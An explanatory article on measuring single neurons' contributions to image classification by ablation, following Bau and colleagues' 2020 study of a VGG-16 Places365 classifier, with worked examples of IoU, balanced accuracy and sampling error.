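# Measuring one neuron's contribution to classifying a concept by removing it and comparing accuracy

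## What are units, concepts and ablation?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "kitchen" or "ski resort". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. They consist of many small computing elements, called neurons or units, whose individual roles nobody designed. Single-unit ablation estimates how much a trained network relies on one of these units. An experimenter switches the unit off, leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and compares accuracy with and without it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) combined this measurement with a method for identifying what each unit responds to. This let them ask whether a unit that responds to snow also helps the network recognise snowy places.

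### Units, classes and concepts

The classifier in the study, VGG-16, is a convolutional network, which processes an image in a series of layers. Each convolutional layer contains filters, which are small grids of learned weights. Each filter slides across the previous layer's output (or the image's pixels, in the first layer) and computes a weighted sum at every position. A further step then sets negative sums to zero. The results form an activation map, with high numbers where the filter's pattern occurs and low numbers elsewhere. A unit is one filter together with its activation map, so switching off a unit switches it off everywhere in the image.

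VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers. The last, conv5_3, has 512 units, each with a map of 14 by 14 positions. Three more layers combine these maps into one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

Classes are the labels that a network learned to output. This network learned from Places365, a collection of about 1.8 million photographs of 365 kinds of place. Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues (2017) explain in *Places* that the list of places goes back to an earlier project that gathered words to complete the phrase "I am in a place". They merged near-synonyms by hand, so "ski lodge" and "ski resort" form a single class. The photographs have no object labels, so a training picture could be labelled as a ski resort, but nothing marked which part of it was snow.

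Snow is a concept, meaning something that people can name in an image whether or not the network has an output for it. This network has no "snow" output, so nobody can measure its accuracy at recognising snow. An experimenter can switch off a unit that responds to snow and see whether the network gets worse at telling ski resorts, which are a class, from other places. The phrase "the unit's contribution to recognising snow" therefore combines two measurements, one of the unit's response to a concept and one of its effect on accuracy for a class.

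### How network dissection labels a unit

Network dissection links units to concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues introduced the procedure in *Network Dissection* (2017), and the 2020 study revised it. It treats each unit as a detector of the pixels that belong to some concept, then looks for the concept that the unit marks best.

A unit outputs a number at each position, so the procedure needs a threshold for what counts as a strong response. Some units produce much larger numbers than others, so Bau and colleagues set a separate threshold for each one. They ran the network over a large set of images, collected each unit's outputs at all positions, and chose the level that only the top 1% of those outputs exceed. The 2017 version used the top 0.5%. On a map of 196 positions, 1% averages about two positions per image, although a unit that responds to something rare may have none in most images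 and dozens in a few. The map is much coarser than the photograph, so they interpolated it to a higher resolution before marking the region above the threshold.

The tightness of the threshold affects which labels units receive. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) varied the threshold on AlexNet, an older and smaller convolutional network. At looser settings, more units received generic labels such as colours and textures. One unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose threshold the best match for both was the colour brown. Settings tighter than 0.5% missed some objects.

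The procedure also needs a mask for every concept, which records the pixels that show it. In 2017 the masks came from Broden, a collection that merged several existing datasets and covered 1,197 concepts. Human annotators had outlined objects and parts, while a program assigned the colour names. For the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues instead used a segmentation model, a separate network that marks the pixels belonging to each of 1,825 concepts. They switched because automatic masks let them test units on images from the classifier's own dataset, which have no hand-drawn outlines, according to the project page for *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). Automatic masks are less reliable, however. The segmentation model's average overlap with the correct outlines was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials, so a low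 score for a unit can partly reflect errors in the mask.

The score itself is intersection over union, or IoU. Write $a_u(x,p)$ for the output of unit $u$ at position $p$ of image $x$, $t_u$ for the unit's threshold, and $s_c(x,p)$ for the mask of concept $c$, which is 1 where the concept is present and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{P\,[\,s_c(x,p)=1 \ \text{and}\ a_u(x,p)>t_u\,]}{P\,[\,s_c(x,p)=1 \ \text{or}\ a_u(x,p)>t_u\,]}$$

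where $P$ is the share of all positions in all images that meet the condition. The top line is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present. The bottom line is the area where at least one of the two holds. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no overlap at all.

The grid below illustrates the arithmetic with an invented image of 16 squares. Each number is the unit's output for that square, and "snow" marks the squares that the mask assigns to snow. The unit's threshold is 2.0.

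| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Row 2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Row 3 | 1.1 snow | 3.0 snow | 2.7 snow | 0.6 |
| Row 4 | 0.8 snow | 2.2 snow | 1.6 snow | 0.4 |

Four squares exceed the threshold, six show snow, and three do both. The union is 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 squares, so the IoU is 3/7, or about 43%. If a second image has five squares of snow and the unit never exceeds its threshold there, the intersection stays at 3, the union grows to 12, and the IoU falls to 25%. The real calculation pools the counts over the whole image set, so every patch of snow that the unit misses in any image lowers its IoU.

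Each unit then takes the label of its highest-scoring concept, provided that the score is high enough. The 2017 version counted a unit as a detector if its IoU was above only 4%, and the 2020 study left units below 4% out of its summary of matched concepts. Bau and colleagues report that changing this threshold changed how many detectors were counted in each network but left the ranking of the networks stable. Even the thirty units showcased on the website for Bau, Zhou and colleagues' *Network Dissection* score only about 6% to 29%. Scores are low partly because each unit is active, by construction, on only 1% of the total area. If a concept such as sky fills 20% of that area, a unit that is active only on sky can reach an IoU of at most 0.01/0.20, or 5%.

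People find many of the labels reasonable. For the 2017 study, paid raters looked at fifteen images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, they accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, where units respond to simple colours and textures, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. These percentages cover only units for which raters had already agreed on a human-written description, so they are weak evidence about the rest.

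The procedure misses some units. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a concept missing from their collection, and the leg of a wooden stool as an example of one too specific for its categories. A method that scores units one at a time also cannot find a group of units that jointly represents a concept.

### From a label to a causal test

Training evidently tends to line concepts up with single units more than with arbitrary mixtures of units. Bau and colleagues tested this in 2017 by replacing the outputs of AlexNet's 256 last-layer units with 256 random mixtures of those outputs. The mixing was a rotation, which loses no information, so the next layer can undo it and the network classifies exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The experiment also shows that most of the labels can disappear without changing the network's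 accuracy.

A unit's label records a correlation. The IoU calculation uses only the unit's activation map and the concept's mask, not the weights that carry the unit's output to later layers. A unit could be active on snow in many photographs but have outgoing weights that are all zero. It would then have a high IoU for snow without influencing any class score. In a less extreme case, later layers might use the unit mainly to tell bathrooms from bedrooms, because white tiles activate it too. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of such methods, accordingly separates explanations based on similarity between a unit and a concept from those based on intervention, and places network dissection in the first group.

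Ablation is an intervention that removes a unit's influence by fixing its output, usually at zero, without retraining the network. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues forced one unit at a time to output zero and left everything else intact. If the class scores change, the missing output is the cause, because nothing else differs between the runs with and without ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists other commonly used replacements for zero, including the unit's average output and its output on a different image.

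The approach comes from lesion studies of the brain. *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?* recounts how the nineteenth-century physician Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and found that they lost coordination and balance without the cerebellum. The inference is weaker with human patients because, as *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* points out, a patient may have had other impairments before the damage. A neural network avoids that difficulty because the experimenter can run the same network on the same images with the unit on and then off.

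In machine learning, "ablation" can also mean leaving a component out of a design, usually before training, to show that the full design scores better. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, credit the computer scientist Allen Newell with bringing the term into the study of technical systems, and note that most "ablation studies" today serve to justify a design. A network that trains without a component can learn to manage without it, so the comparison does not show what a finished network uses. Pruning, which removes units, resembles single-unit ablation more closely, but its purpose is to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs, and engineers often retrain the network afterwards to recover the lost accuracy.

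Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied neuroscience-style ablation to a very small network that classified handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They removed each unit by setting its incoming weights to zero. In their network this is the same as fixing the unit's output at zero, because the units had no bias term, a constant that would otherwise still contribute to the output. The largest drop in overall accuracy from removing one of the 20 first-layer units was 44.5 percentage points, and the network then failed on most examples of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing another unit lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points and affected the digit 1 by far the most. Removing a third lowered it by only 1.4 points. Removing a fourth lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points, a gain that the overall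 figure alone would not show.

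## How is one unit's contribution to one class calculated?

Earlier studies had often measured how removing a unit changed accuracy averaged over all classes. Bau and colleagues wanted more detail, so they measured the effect on each class separately. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on a set of labelled test images and record its answers.
2. For a class $c$, score the answers on the two-way problem of telling $c$ from all the other classes. Call the result $A(c)$.
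3. Ablate one unit $u$ by setting its output to zero in every image, with no retraining.
4. Run the altered network on the same images and score its answers in the same way. Call the result $A_{-u}(c)$.
5. Subtract the second score from the first, restore the unit, and repeat for every other unit and class.

Removing a unit can change the network's answers for every class, so one run per unit is enough to measure its contribution to all of them. For the 512 units of conv5_3 and the 365 classes of Places365, 513 runs over the test images (one with the network intact and 512 with one unit removed) yield 186,880 accuracy differences.

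Skipping retraining also saves a great deal of time. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) removed many different sets of units and kept all the weights fixed, because even a short retraining for each set would have taken too much computation.

### Accuracy for a single class

In the two-way test, the network is right about an image of class $c$ if it labels the image $c$. It is right about any other image if it gives any label except $c$. The images of class $c$ are the positives and the rest are the negatives, and the two groups carry equal weight, whatever their sizes:

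$$A(c)=\tfrac12\Big(P[\text{label is } c \mid \text{image is } c]+P[\text{label is not } c \mid \text{image is not } c]\Big)$$

The equal weights matter because there are so few positives. The Places365 validation set, which the network never saw in training, has 36,500 photographs, 100 for each class. A network that never answered "ski resort" would still classify 36,400 of them correctly, or 99.7%. Its balanced accuracy would be no better than random guessing, at 50%, the average of 0% on the positives and 100% on the negatives.

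The main text of the 2020 paper describes this test in words, without a formula, and doesn't specify how 365 scores become a yes or a no. The formula above uses the simplest rule, where the output counts as a "yes" when $c$ has the highest score of all classes.

Under that rule, false alarms are rare. The intact network mislabels 46.7% of the validation photographs, or about 17,000. That averages about 47 false alarms for each of the 365 classes, or 0.13% of a class's 36,400 negatives. For a typical class, the second half of the formula therefore starts close to 100%, and most of the change after an ablation comes from the first half.

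This affects comparisons with an earlier study by some of the same researchers. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) defined a "class accuracy drop" using only the class's own images. If false alarms stay rare, a 20-point drop on that measure corresponds to about 10 points of balanced accuracy. The measure also leaves out false alarms. If removing a unit made the network label every photograph "ski resort", accuracy on ski resorts would rise to 100% and the removal would look like an improvement, although balanced accuracy would fall to 50%.

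### The accuracy gain and a worked example

The accuracy gain of unit $u$ for class $c$ is the difference between the two scores:

$$\mathrm{gain}(u,c)=A(c)-A_{-u}(c)$$

The gain is positive when the unit helps the network with that class. Bau and colleagues do not use the term "gain". They write of the "damage" that removing a unit causes, and both their paper and the notes to their published code refer to its "impact" on accuracy. Zhou and colleagues call their version an accuracy drop. *The Gradient-Causal Gap* (2026) uses "causal importance" for baseline accuracy minus accuracy after ablation, although its ablation replaces a component's output with its average instead of zero. The subtraction is the same whether the result is described as what the network loses without the unit ("damage" or "drop") or what it has because of the unit ("gain").

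The following invented test has 100 photographs of ski resorts and 100 of other places.

| | Ski resorts correct | Other places correct | Single-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit present | 85 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 81.5% |
| Unit ablated | 76 of 100 | 79 of 100 | 77.5% |

The gain is 81.5 − 77.5 = 4 percentage points. Without the unit, the network misses nine more ski resorts but raises one fewer false alarm, and (9 − 1) / 2 = 4. The example has far more false alarms than a 365-class network would normally produce, which makes it easier to see how the second column affects the result.

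This effect would barely show in overall accuracy. In a test with 100 photographs of each of 365 classes, classifying nine fewer ski resorts correctly lowers overall accuracy by 9/36,500, or 0.025 percentage points. As Zhou and colleagues point out, when every class has the same number of test images, the drop in overall accuracy is the average of the drops in the individual classes. A large loss in one class is therefore divided by 365, and small improvements in other classes can cancel what remains.

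In an AlexNet trained to recognise places, Zhou and colleagues removed a unit in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds. Accuracy fell by 23 points on photographs of youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms, but overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so these two losses lowered it by about 0.10 points, roughly half of the total fall.

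### Negative gains

Some units have a negative gain for a class, which means the network classifies that class more accurately without them. Meyes and colleagues found that removing one unit from their small network raised its accuracy on the digit 5. They asked whether removing suitable units could raise a trained network's accuracy above the level it had reached in training. Bau and colleagues report that removing the least important units for a class can improve accuracy on that class.

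The word "gain" can be confusing when removing a unit raises accuracy. A unit's accuracy gain is the accuracy with the unit present minus the accuracy with it removed. If removing a unit raises accuracy on a class from 80% to 82%, the unit's accuracy gain is −2 points.

### The gain after other units have gone

The same subtraction works in a network that has already lost some units. Let $K$ be the set of units already removed and $A_{-K}(c)$ the network's accuracy on class $c$ without them. The gain of a further unit $u$ is then

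$$\mathrm{gain}(u,c\mid K)=A_{-K}(c)-A_{-(K\cup\{u\})}(c)$$

If $K$ is empty, this is the ordinary gain. Otherwise it can be very different. Suppose accuracy on a class is 80% with the network intact, 78% without unit $u$, 77% without unit $v$, and 68% without both. The ordinary gain is 80 − 78 = 2 points for $u$ and 80 − 77 = 3 points for $v$. But the gain of $v$ is 78 − 68 = 10 points if $u$ has already been removed, and the gain of $u$ is 77 − 68 = 9 points if $v$ has already been removed.

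The two single gains add up to 5 points, but removing both units lowers accuracy by 12. Conditional gains, each measured after the earlier units have been removed, add up to 12 in either order (2 + 10 or 3 + 9). For any set of units, the conditional gains add up to the accuracy lost by removing the whole set. The order of removal changes how this total is divided among the units, but not the total.

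Ghorbani and Zou write this quantity as $V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)$, where $V$ is any measure of performance, $i$ is a unit and $S$ is the set of other units still working, unlike $K$, which is the set of removed units. Zhou and colleagues used conditional gains when they removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Bau and colleagues ranked units by their individual effects in the intact network, then removed the highest-ranked ones together. The two approaches can select different units, because the second never remeasures a unit's effect after other units are removed.

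### How precise is a measured gain?

A classifier should give the same answers each time it runs on the same photographs, so the 4-point gain in the worked example is exact for those 200 photographs. The gain would be somewhat higher or lower with other photographs, because another hundred photographs of ski resorts would include a different mix of easy and hard pictures. The standard error is the typical size of this variation.

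For a share $p$ of $n$ images, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It is 3.6 points for 85 of 100 ski resorts and 4.1 points for 78 of 100 other places. Single-class accuracy averages the two shares, so its standard error is half of $\sqrt{3.6^2+4.1^2}$, or 2.7 points. The score after the ablation has a standard error of about 3.0 points. If the experimenter had used fresh photographs for the second run, the standard error of the difference would be 4.0 points. That is as large as the gain, so the result would be compatible with the unit having no effect.

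Using the same photographs in both runs gives a more precise answer. A picture so unclear that the network fails on it both times lowers both scores equally and cancels in the subtraction. Only photographs whose result changes, from right to wrong or from wrong to right, affect the gain. Let $f$ be the share of photographs whose result changes in either direction and $d$ the share that changes from right to wrong minus the share that changes from wrong to right. With the subscript 1 for positives and 0 for negatives, the standard error of the gain is

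$$\mathrm{SE}=\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{f_1-d_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{f_0-d_0^2}{n_0}}$$

The table does not determine $f$. Nine ski resorts might have gone from right to wrong and one other place from wrong to right, with nothing else changing. The standard error would then be 1.5 points, and an approximate 95% range for the true gain would run from 1 to 7 points. Alternatively, eleven ski resorts might have gone from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, while two other places went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. The standard error would then be 2.1 points, and the range would just include zero. Both cases give the same totals, so an experimenter who records only the two accuracies cannot tell them apart.

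The smallest effect the test can detect also depends on the number of images per class. With 100 photographs of a class, one changed result moves accuracy on that class's images by 1 percentage point and balanced accuracy by half a point. Zhou and colleagues also tested networks on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 object classes and 50 validation images per class. There, one changed result moves class accuracy by 2 points, so a 4-point drop could come from only two photographs.

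The Places test set had 200 images per class, so the 23-point drop for youth hostels means a net loss of about 46 correctly classified photographs. If all the changes went from right to wrong, the standard error of the drop is about 3 points. Even if every one of the 200 results had changed in one direction or the other, it would be about 7. The drop is too large to dismiss as sampling error, although an experimenter who picks the worst-affected of many classes needs to allow for that choice.

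### Why the largest measured drops tend to be exaggerated

When units are ranked by accuracy gain, those whose removal lowers measured accuracy the most come first. A unit can rank high because the network relies on it heavily, or because the test happened to include photographs on which removing it did unusual harm. The largest measured gain is therefore, on average, larger than that unit's true gain.

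Suppose none of a layer's 512 units has any real influence on a class, and each measured gain has a standard error of 1.5 points. If the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the largest of the 512 measured gains will average about 4.6 points, which is more than the gain in the worked example.

The same bias arises when an experimenter tests one unit on many classes and reports the worst-affected class, as Zhou and colleagues did with their "max class accuracy drop". If removing a unit changed 4% of results from right to wrong and another 4% from wrong to right at random, the largest drop would typically be about 6 points with 200 images in each of 365 classes, and about 13 points with 50 images in each of 1,000 classes, as in ImageNet.

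A 23-point drop among the Places classes is well outside that range. Which classes lost accuracy is further evidence that the largest drops were real. Zhou and colleagues found that the classes that lost the most matched what the unit responded to, such as waterfalls, fountains and hot springs for a unit that responded to waterfalls. A few classes improved slightly, but these had no evident connection with the unit. If the changes were random, the classes that got worse would be no more related to the unit than the classes that improved.

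To deal with selection bias, Bau and colleagues ranked the units by their individual effects on ski resort accuracy in the training set, then removed groups of units in that order and tested the network on the held-out validation set. They used separate images for the test to avoid "overfitting to the evaluation data". If a unit ranked high only by chance on the training images, its advantage would not carry over to the validation images. In the imaginary layer where no unit matters, the top unit's gain of 4.6 points would fall to about zero on average in the second test.

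The training set is also much larger. It has 1.8 million photographs, or about 4,900 per class, so a ranking that used all of them would have about one-seventh the sampling error of a ranking based on 100 per class.

Ranking units on training images has a disadvantage, however, because the network has already adjusted its weights to those images. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. These networks lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the correct labels. A unit might therefore matter more for images the network has partly memorised than for new ones. Such a unit could rank too high, but removing it would then cause a smaller drop in accuracy on the held-out images, so the error would not inflate the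 final figure.

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out images throughout, which avoids memorisation. The maximum drop is still biased, because they used the same held-out images to identify the worst-affected class and to measure its drop. Removing this bias would require measuring the drop on a second held-out set.

Ghorbani and Zou split the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet into two halves, one for estimating each unit's importance and one for testing. They wanted to find the 100 most important of 17,216 units. As they measured, they calculated upper and lower confidence bounds for each unit's importance, and they kept measuring only the units whose bounds left it unclear whether they belonged in the top 100. Their measure averages a unit's gain over many sets of missing units, but the same approach would also suit simple gains.

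### Accuracy compared with loss

Accuracy changes only when the network's answer changes. Suppose the intact network gives a photograph of a ski resort a 70% probability of being a ski resort, and removing a unit lowers this to 45%, with no other class above 30%. The answer is still "ski resort", so accuracy stays the same. On another ski resort photograph, the probability falls from 41% to 39% while a rival class stays at 40%. This much smaller change lowers accuracy because the network's answer is now wrong.

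An experimenter can instead record the probability of the correct class, or the loss, which the network is usually trained to reduce. Classifiers typically use cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It is 0 when the network gives that class a probability of 1, and it grows as the probability falls. In the first photograph the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.80, and in the second only from 0.89 to 0.94, so loss ranks the two changes in the opposite order from accuracy.

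Morcos and colleagues used loss on test images to compare the effects of removing single units. Loss is suited to measuring small effects because every image contributes to the average, not only the few whose answers change. A unit that leaves accuracy unchanged may still make the network more confident in hundreds of correct answers.

Loss also has weaknesses. It has no upper limit, so a few photographs that the network confidently misclassifies can dominate the average. It can also rise without any label changing, if removing a unit makes the network slightly less confident about everything. And a loss of 0.4 is little help in estimating how many ski resorts the network will miss.

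Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, combined the two. For each image they calculated

$$I=\frac{\Delta\mathrm{Acc}-\Delta L}{2}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}$ is the change in correctness due to the unit's presence, as a share of all the network's correct answers, and $\Delta L$ is the change in loss, as a share of its total loss. The minus sign is there because a lower loss is better, so a positive $I$ means that the unit helps. Before calculating the loss they rescaled the network's probabilities to make its confidence match its accuracy more closely.

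A score for each image shows which images account for a unit's influence. Oikarinen and Weng removed the units in ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, one at a time and added up the absolute values of these scores. On average, the 10% of images that activated a unit most strongly accounted for about 31% of its total effect, and the top 0.2% for only 1.5%, so most of the effect came from images that activated the unit less. Network dissection assigns labels from the strongest 1% of a unit's outputs, so a unit's label and its accuracy gain can depend on largely different images.

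## What did the 2020 study find in a scene classifier?

Bau and colleagues applied this procedure to the 512 units of conv5_3 in their Places365 classifier. These units matched 51 kinds of object, more than in any other layer, as well as 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The researchers ranked the units for each class, then removed groups of them and measured accuracy on the 36,500 validation photographs.

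### The ski resort test

The four units that mattered most for classifying ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The ranking used only changes in accuracy, and the labels came only from overlap with image regions, so the method did not guarantee that the top units would have labels that fit a ski resort. Removing these four units lowered single-class accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to chance. Bau and colleagues also did the opposite, keeping the top 20 units and removing the other 492.

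| Units removed from conv5_3 | Ski resort accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Chance level | 50% | 0.27% |

Balanced accuracy makes the loss look smaller than it is. Under the highest-score rule, an accuracy of 81.4% means the network recognised about 63 of the 100 ski resorts. At 64.0% it recognised about 28, and at 53.5% about 7.

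The fall in overall accuracy from 53.3% to 52.6% means the classifier got about 250 fewer photographs right. Ski resorts account for about 56 of these, and the other 364 classes together account for about 200. The 20 units therefore also help the classifier recognize other classes. The total doesn't show whether this loss was spread across many classes or concentrated in a few.

A group's importance is easier to judge next to the effect of removing other units. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) makes this comparison for CLIP-ViT, a model that classifies images by matching them to text. Removing the groups of connected units that the method identified lowered accuracy by 33.85 percentage points, while removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.81. The main text of the 2020 paper has no test with 20 random units, but it includes a harsher comparison, in which removing the 492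 least important units, almost 25 times as many, lowered accuracy on ski resorts by only 3.7 points.

### Necessary and sufficient groups

The removal test shows that the 20 units are necessary as a group. With only the other 492 units and no retraining, the network's ski resort accuracy is not much above chance. The test does not show that the 20 units would be enough on their own, since they might depend on other units in the layer.

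The keep-only test shows that the 20 units are nearly sufficient, because they preserve most of the accuracy without the rest of the layer. It does not show that they are necessary. If a separate group of units also carried enough information to recognise ski resorts, removing either group would do little harm. Bau and colleagues tested both keeping and removing the same 20 units. Together, the results indicate that most of the information the network uses to recognise ski resorts passes through those units at conv5_3.

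The result applies only to conv5_3. Each filter in that layer combines the maps of all 512 units in the layer before it, and those units were still working. The three layers that turn the conv5_3 maps into class scores were also still working. Keeping only 20 units in every layer would be a much more severe test.

The network could have reached 77.7% accuracy while wrongly labelling many photographs as ski resorts. With 492 units missing, it labelled about 98% of all photographs incorrectly, and many of its wrong answers may have been "ski resort". A network would score 77.7% if it recognised 55 of 100 ski resorts with almost no false alarms. It would get the same score if it recognised 95 of 100 and gave the same label to about 40% of all other photographs. In both cases the 20 units carry information that separates ski resorts from other places, but the second network would be almost useless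 for finding ski resorts in a large collection.

Neither test measures how much any single unit contributes. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a course page about the study, reports that removing the snow unit alone lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 9–10%. If this means percentage points, it is more than half of the 17.4 points lost when all four units are removed. But the snow unit does not necessarily cause half of the group's effect, because the four individual losses need not add up to 17.4.

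Dividing the group's loss equally among its units would be no better. Removing all 20 units lowered accuracy by 27.9 points, an average of 1.4 per unit, which is far below the figure for snow. The group might include units that contribute nothing.

The order of removal also matters, because a unit removed later can look less important simply because there is less accuracy left to lose. Removing the first four units lowered accuracy by 17.4 points to 64.0%, only 14 points above chance. Removing the next 16 lowered it by only another 10.5 points.

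### Results for all 365 classes

Bau and colleagues repeated both tests for every class, using the 20 units most important to that class. Removing those units lowered single-class accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by an average of only 3.6 points.

Under the highest-score rule, the intact network's overall accuracy of 53.3% corresponds to an average single-class accuracy of about 76.6%. Removing a class's top 20 units therefore lowers single-class accuracy by about 24 points on average, more than six times the drop from removing all the other units.

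These groups must overlap heavily. The 365 classes have groups of 20 units each, or 7,300 places in total, but there are only 512 units, so a unit appears in about 14 groups on average. Bau and colleagues report that different combinations of units support different classes. For example, a snow unit could contribute to ski resorts alongside a house unit, and to another snowy place alongside a different unit.

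The 2020 study also found that a unit important to a class is usually more active on images of that class, so the network seems to recognise places mainly by what is present in them. It could also have relied on the inactivity of units that respond to other places, but such units were less common among the important ones.

### Important units match concepts better

Some units matter to many classes and others to few or none. For each unit, Bau and colleagues counted the classes that had it among their four most important units, then compared this count with the unit's best IoU score. Units that were important to more classes tended to have higher scores, meaning they matched a concept more closely.

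One possible explanation is that a general-purpose concept helps to identify many kinds of scene. A unit that responds cleanly to trees, for example, can help to distinguish a forest from an office and a park from a car park. A unit that serves a single class could respond to any mixture of shapes and colours that sets that class apart, even if people have no common word for that mixture.

The list of concepts may also contribute to the pattern. The segmentation model learned its concepts from a collection of scenes, so the list is more likely to include things that appear in many kinds of place than things found in only one. A unit that detects a concept missing from the list gets a low score, however accurate it is. The comparison therefore shows that important units match a listed concept more often, but the less important units may still respond to something recognisable that isn't on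 the list.

The count also doesn't measure how much a unit improves accuracy. A unit that is the fourth most important for 30 classes gets a higher count than one that is the most important for a single class, even if removing the latter lowers accuracy on that class far more.

### When removing units helps

Removing some of the least important units can raise accuracy on ski resorts because the network's answer is the class with the highest score. A unit that raises the score of a similar place can make the network mislabel a ski resort, and without that unit "ski resort" may have the highest score.

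A higher single-class accuracy does not always mean a better classifier. Suppose a network recognises 63 of 100 ski resorts and raises 50 false alarms among the 36,400 other photographs. After some units are removed, it recognises 70 but raises 400 false alarms. Its balanced accuracy rises from 81.4% to 84.5%, because the 350 extra false alarms are less than 1% of the other photographs. The network now classifies seven more ski resorts correctly but may misclassify up to 350 more photographs of other places.

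The effect also appears in audio. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) describes a test on a model that classified music by genre. The experimenters set to zero 26 units that responded specifically to both classical music and jazz. Accuracy on country and pop improved, which they attribute to the model having relied too heavily on those units.

### Reading a concept from the airplane unit

Bau and colleagues also tested how well a single unit could detect a concept. Unit 150 of conv5_3 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%, although Places365 has no airplane class. The dataset has classes for airfields, airport terminals, hangars, landing decks and runways, but photographs of these places do not always contain an airplane.

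They tested this unit on photographs from ImageNet, which the network had not been trained on. Two of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, airliners and warplanes, counted as airplanes. If any value on the unit's map exceeded 23.4, they classified the image as an airplane. This rule reached a balanced accuracy of 85.6%.

That figure is higher than the intact network's 81.4% for ski resorts, but the two measure different things. The airplane test measures what an observer can learn about airplanes from unit 150. Like an IoU score, it doesn't show whether later layers use the unit. To find out, an experimenter has to remove the unit and measure accuracy on a class such as airfields. A small drop would be hard to interpret, because other units in the layer also match airplanes and might make up for the loss.

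*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied an aircraft image classifier using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's outputs as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Suppressing one selected feature across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by only 0.098 on average, and its probability by less than 0.001. Suppressing random features had almost no effect. The selected features marked regions relevant to the prediction, but the classifier did not depend on any one of them.

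Calling a unit a "detector" can also overstate its accuracy. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined seven units that network dissection had labelled as bus detectors in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on Places365. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, of which 300 showed buses. The most precise unit's activation averaged 157.6 on buses and 15.2 on the other photographs, but only 53 of the 100 photographs that activated it most strongly showed a bus. For the other six units, that number ranged from 8 to 45.

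These results are compatible with a high balanced accuracy because images of any one kind of object are rare. If unit 150 misclassifies 14.4% of airplanes and 14.4% of other images, then in every 1,000 ImageNet photographs it flags fewer than two airplanes and about 144 images of other things, so only about 1% of the flagged images show an airplane. Gale and colleagues conclude that such units are not object detectors, although they accept that this depends partly on how the term is defined. The units still carry information about objects, since 53 buses in the top 100 is far more than the 0.3 expected by chance.

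### Image generators and adversarial attacks

A classifier outputs only class scores, so an experimenter cannot see directly what it fails to detect when a unit is removed. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021) gives the example of a unit that responds to hats. Removing it lowers accuracy on baseball fields and construction sites, which suggests that the network no longer detects caps and helmets, but Bau calls such evidence "circumstantial".

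Removing units from an image generator has a visible effect, because the output is a picture. Bau and colleagues removed the 20 units that best matched trees from one layer of a generator trained to produce pictures of churches. Over 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, while buildings remained and parts that the trees had hidden came into view. They also strongly activated 20 door units at chosen positions. This often added a door to a building but almost never to a tree or the sky, so the units' effect depended on the surrounding scene.

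The last experiment with the classifier used adversarial attacks, which make changes to an image that are too small for a person to see but cause the network to mislabel it. When an attack turned a ski resort into a "bedroom", activity fell in the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees. It rose in units for beds, heads and sofas, although the picture contained none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units whose activity changed most were the ones that ablation had identified as important to the original class or the false one. The attacks did not use the ablation ranking, so this agreement is independent support for it.

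## Are the units that respond most to a class the ones it needs?

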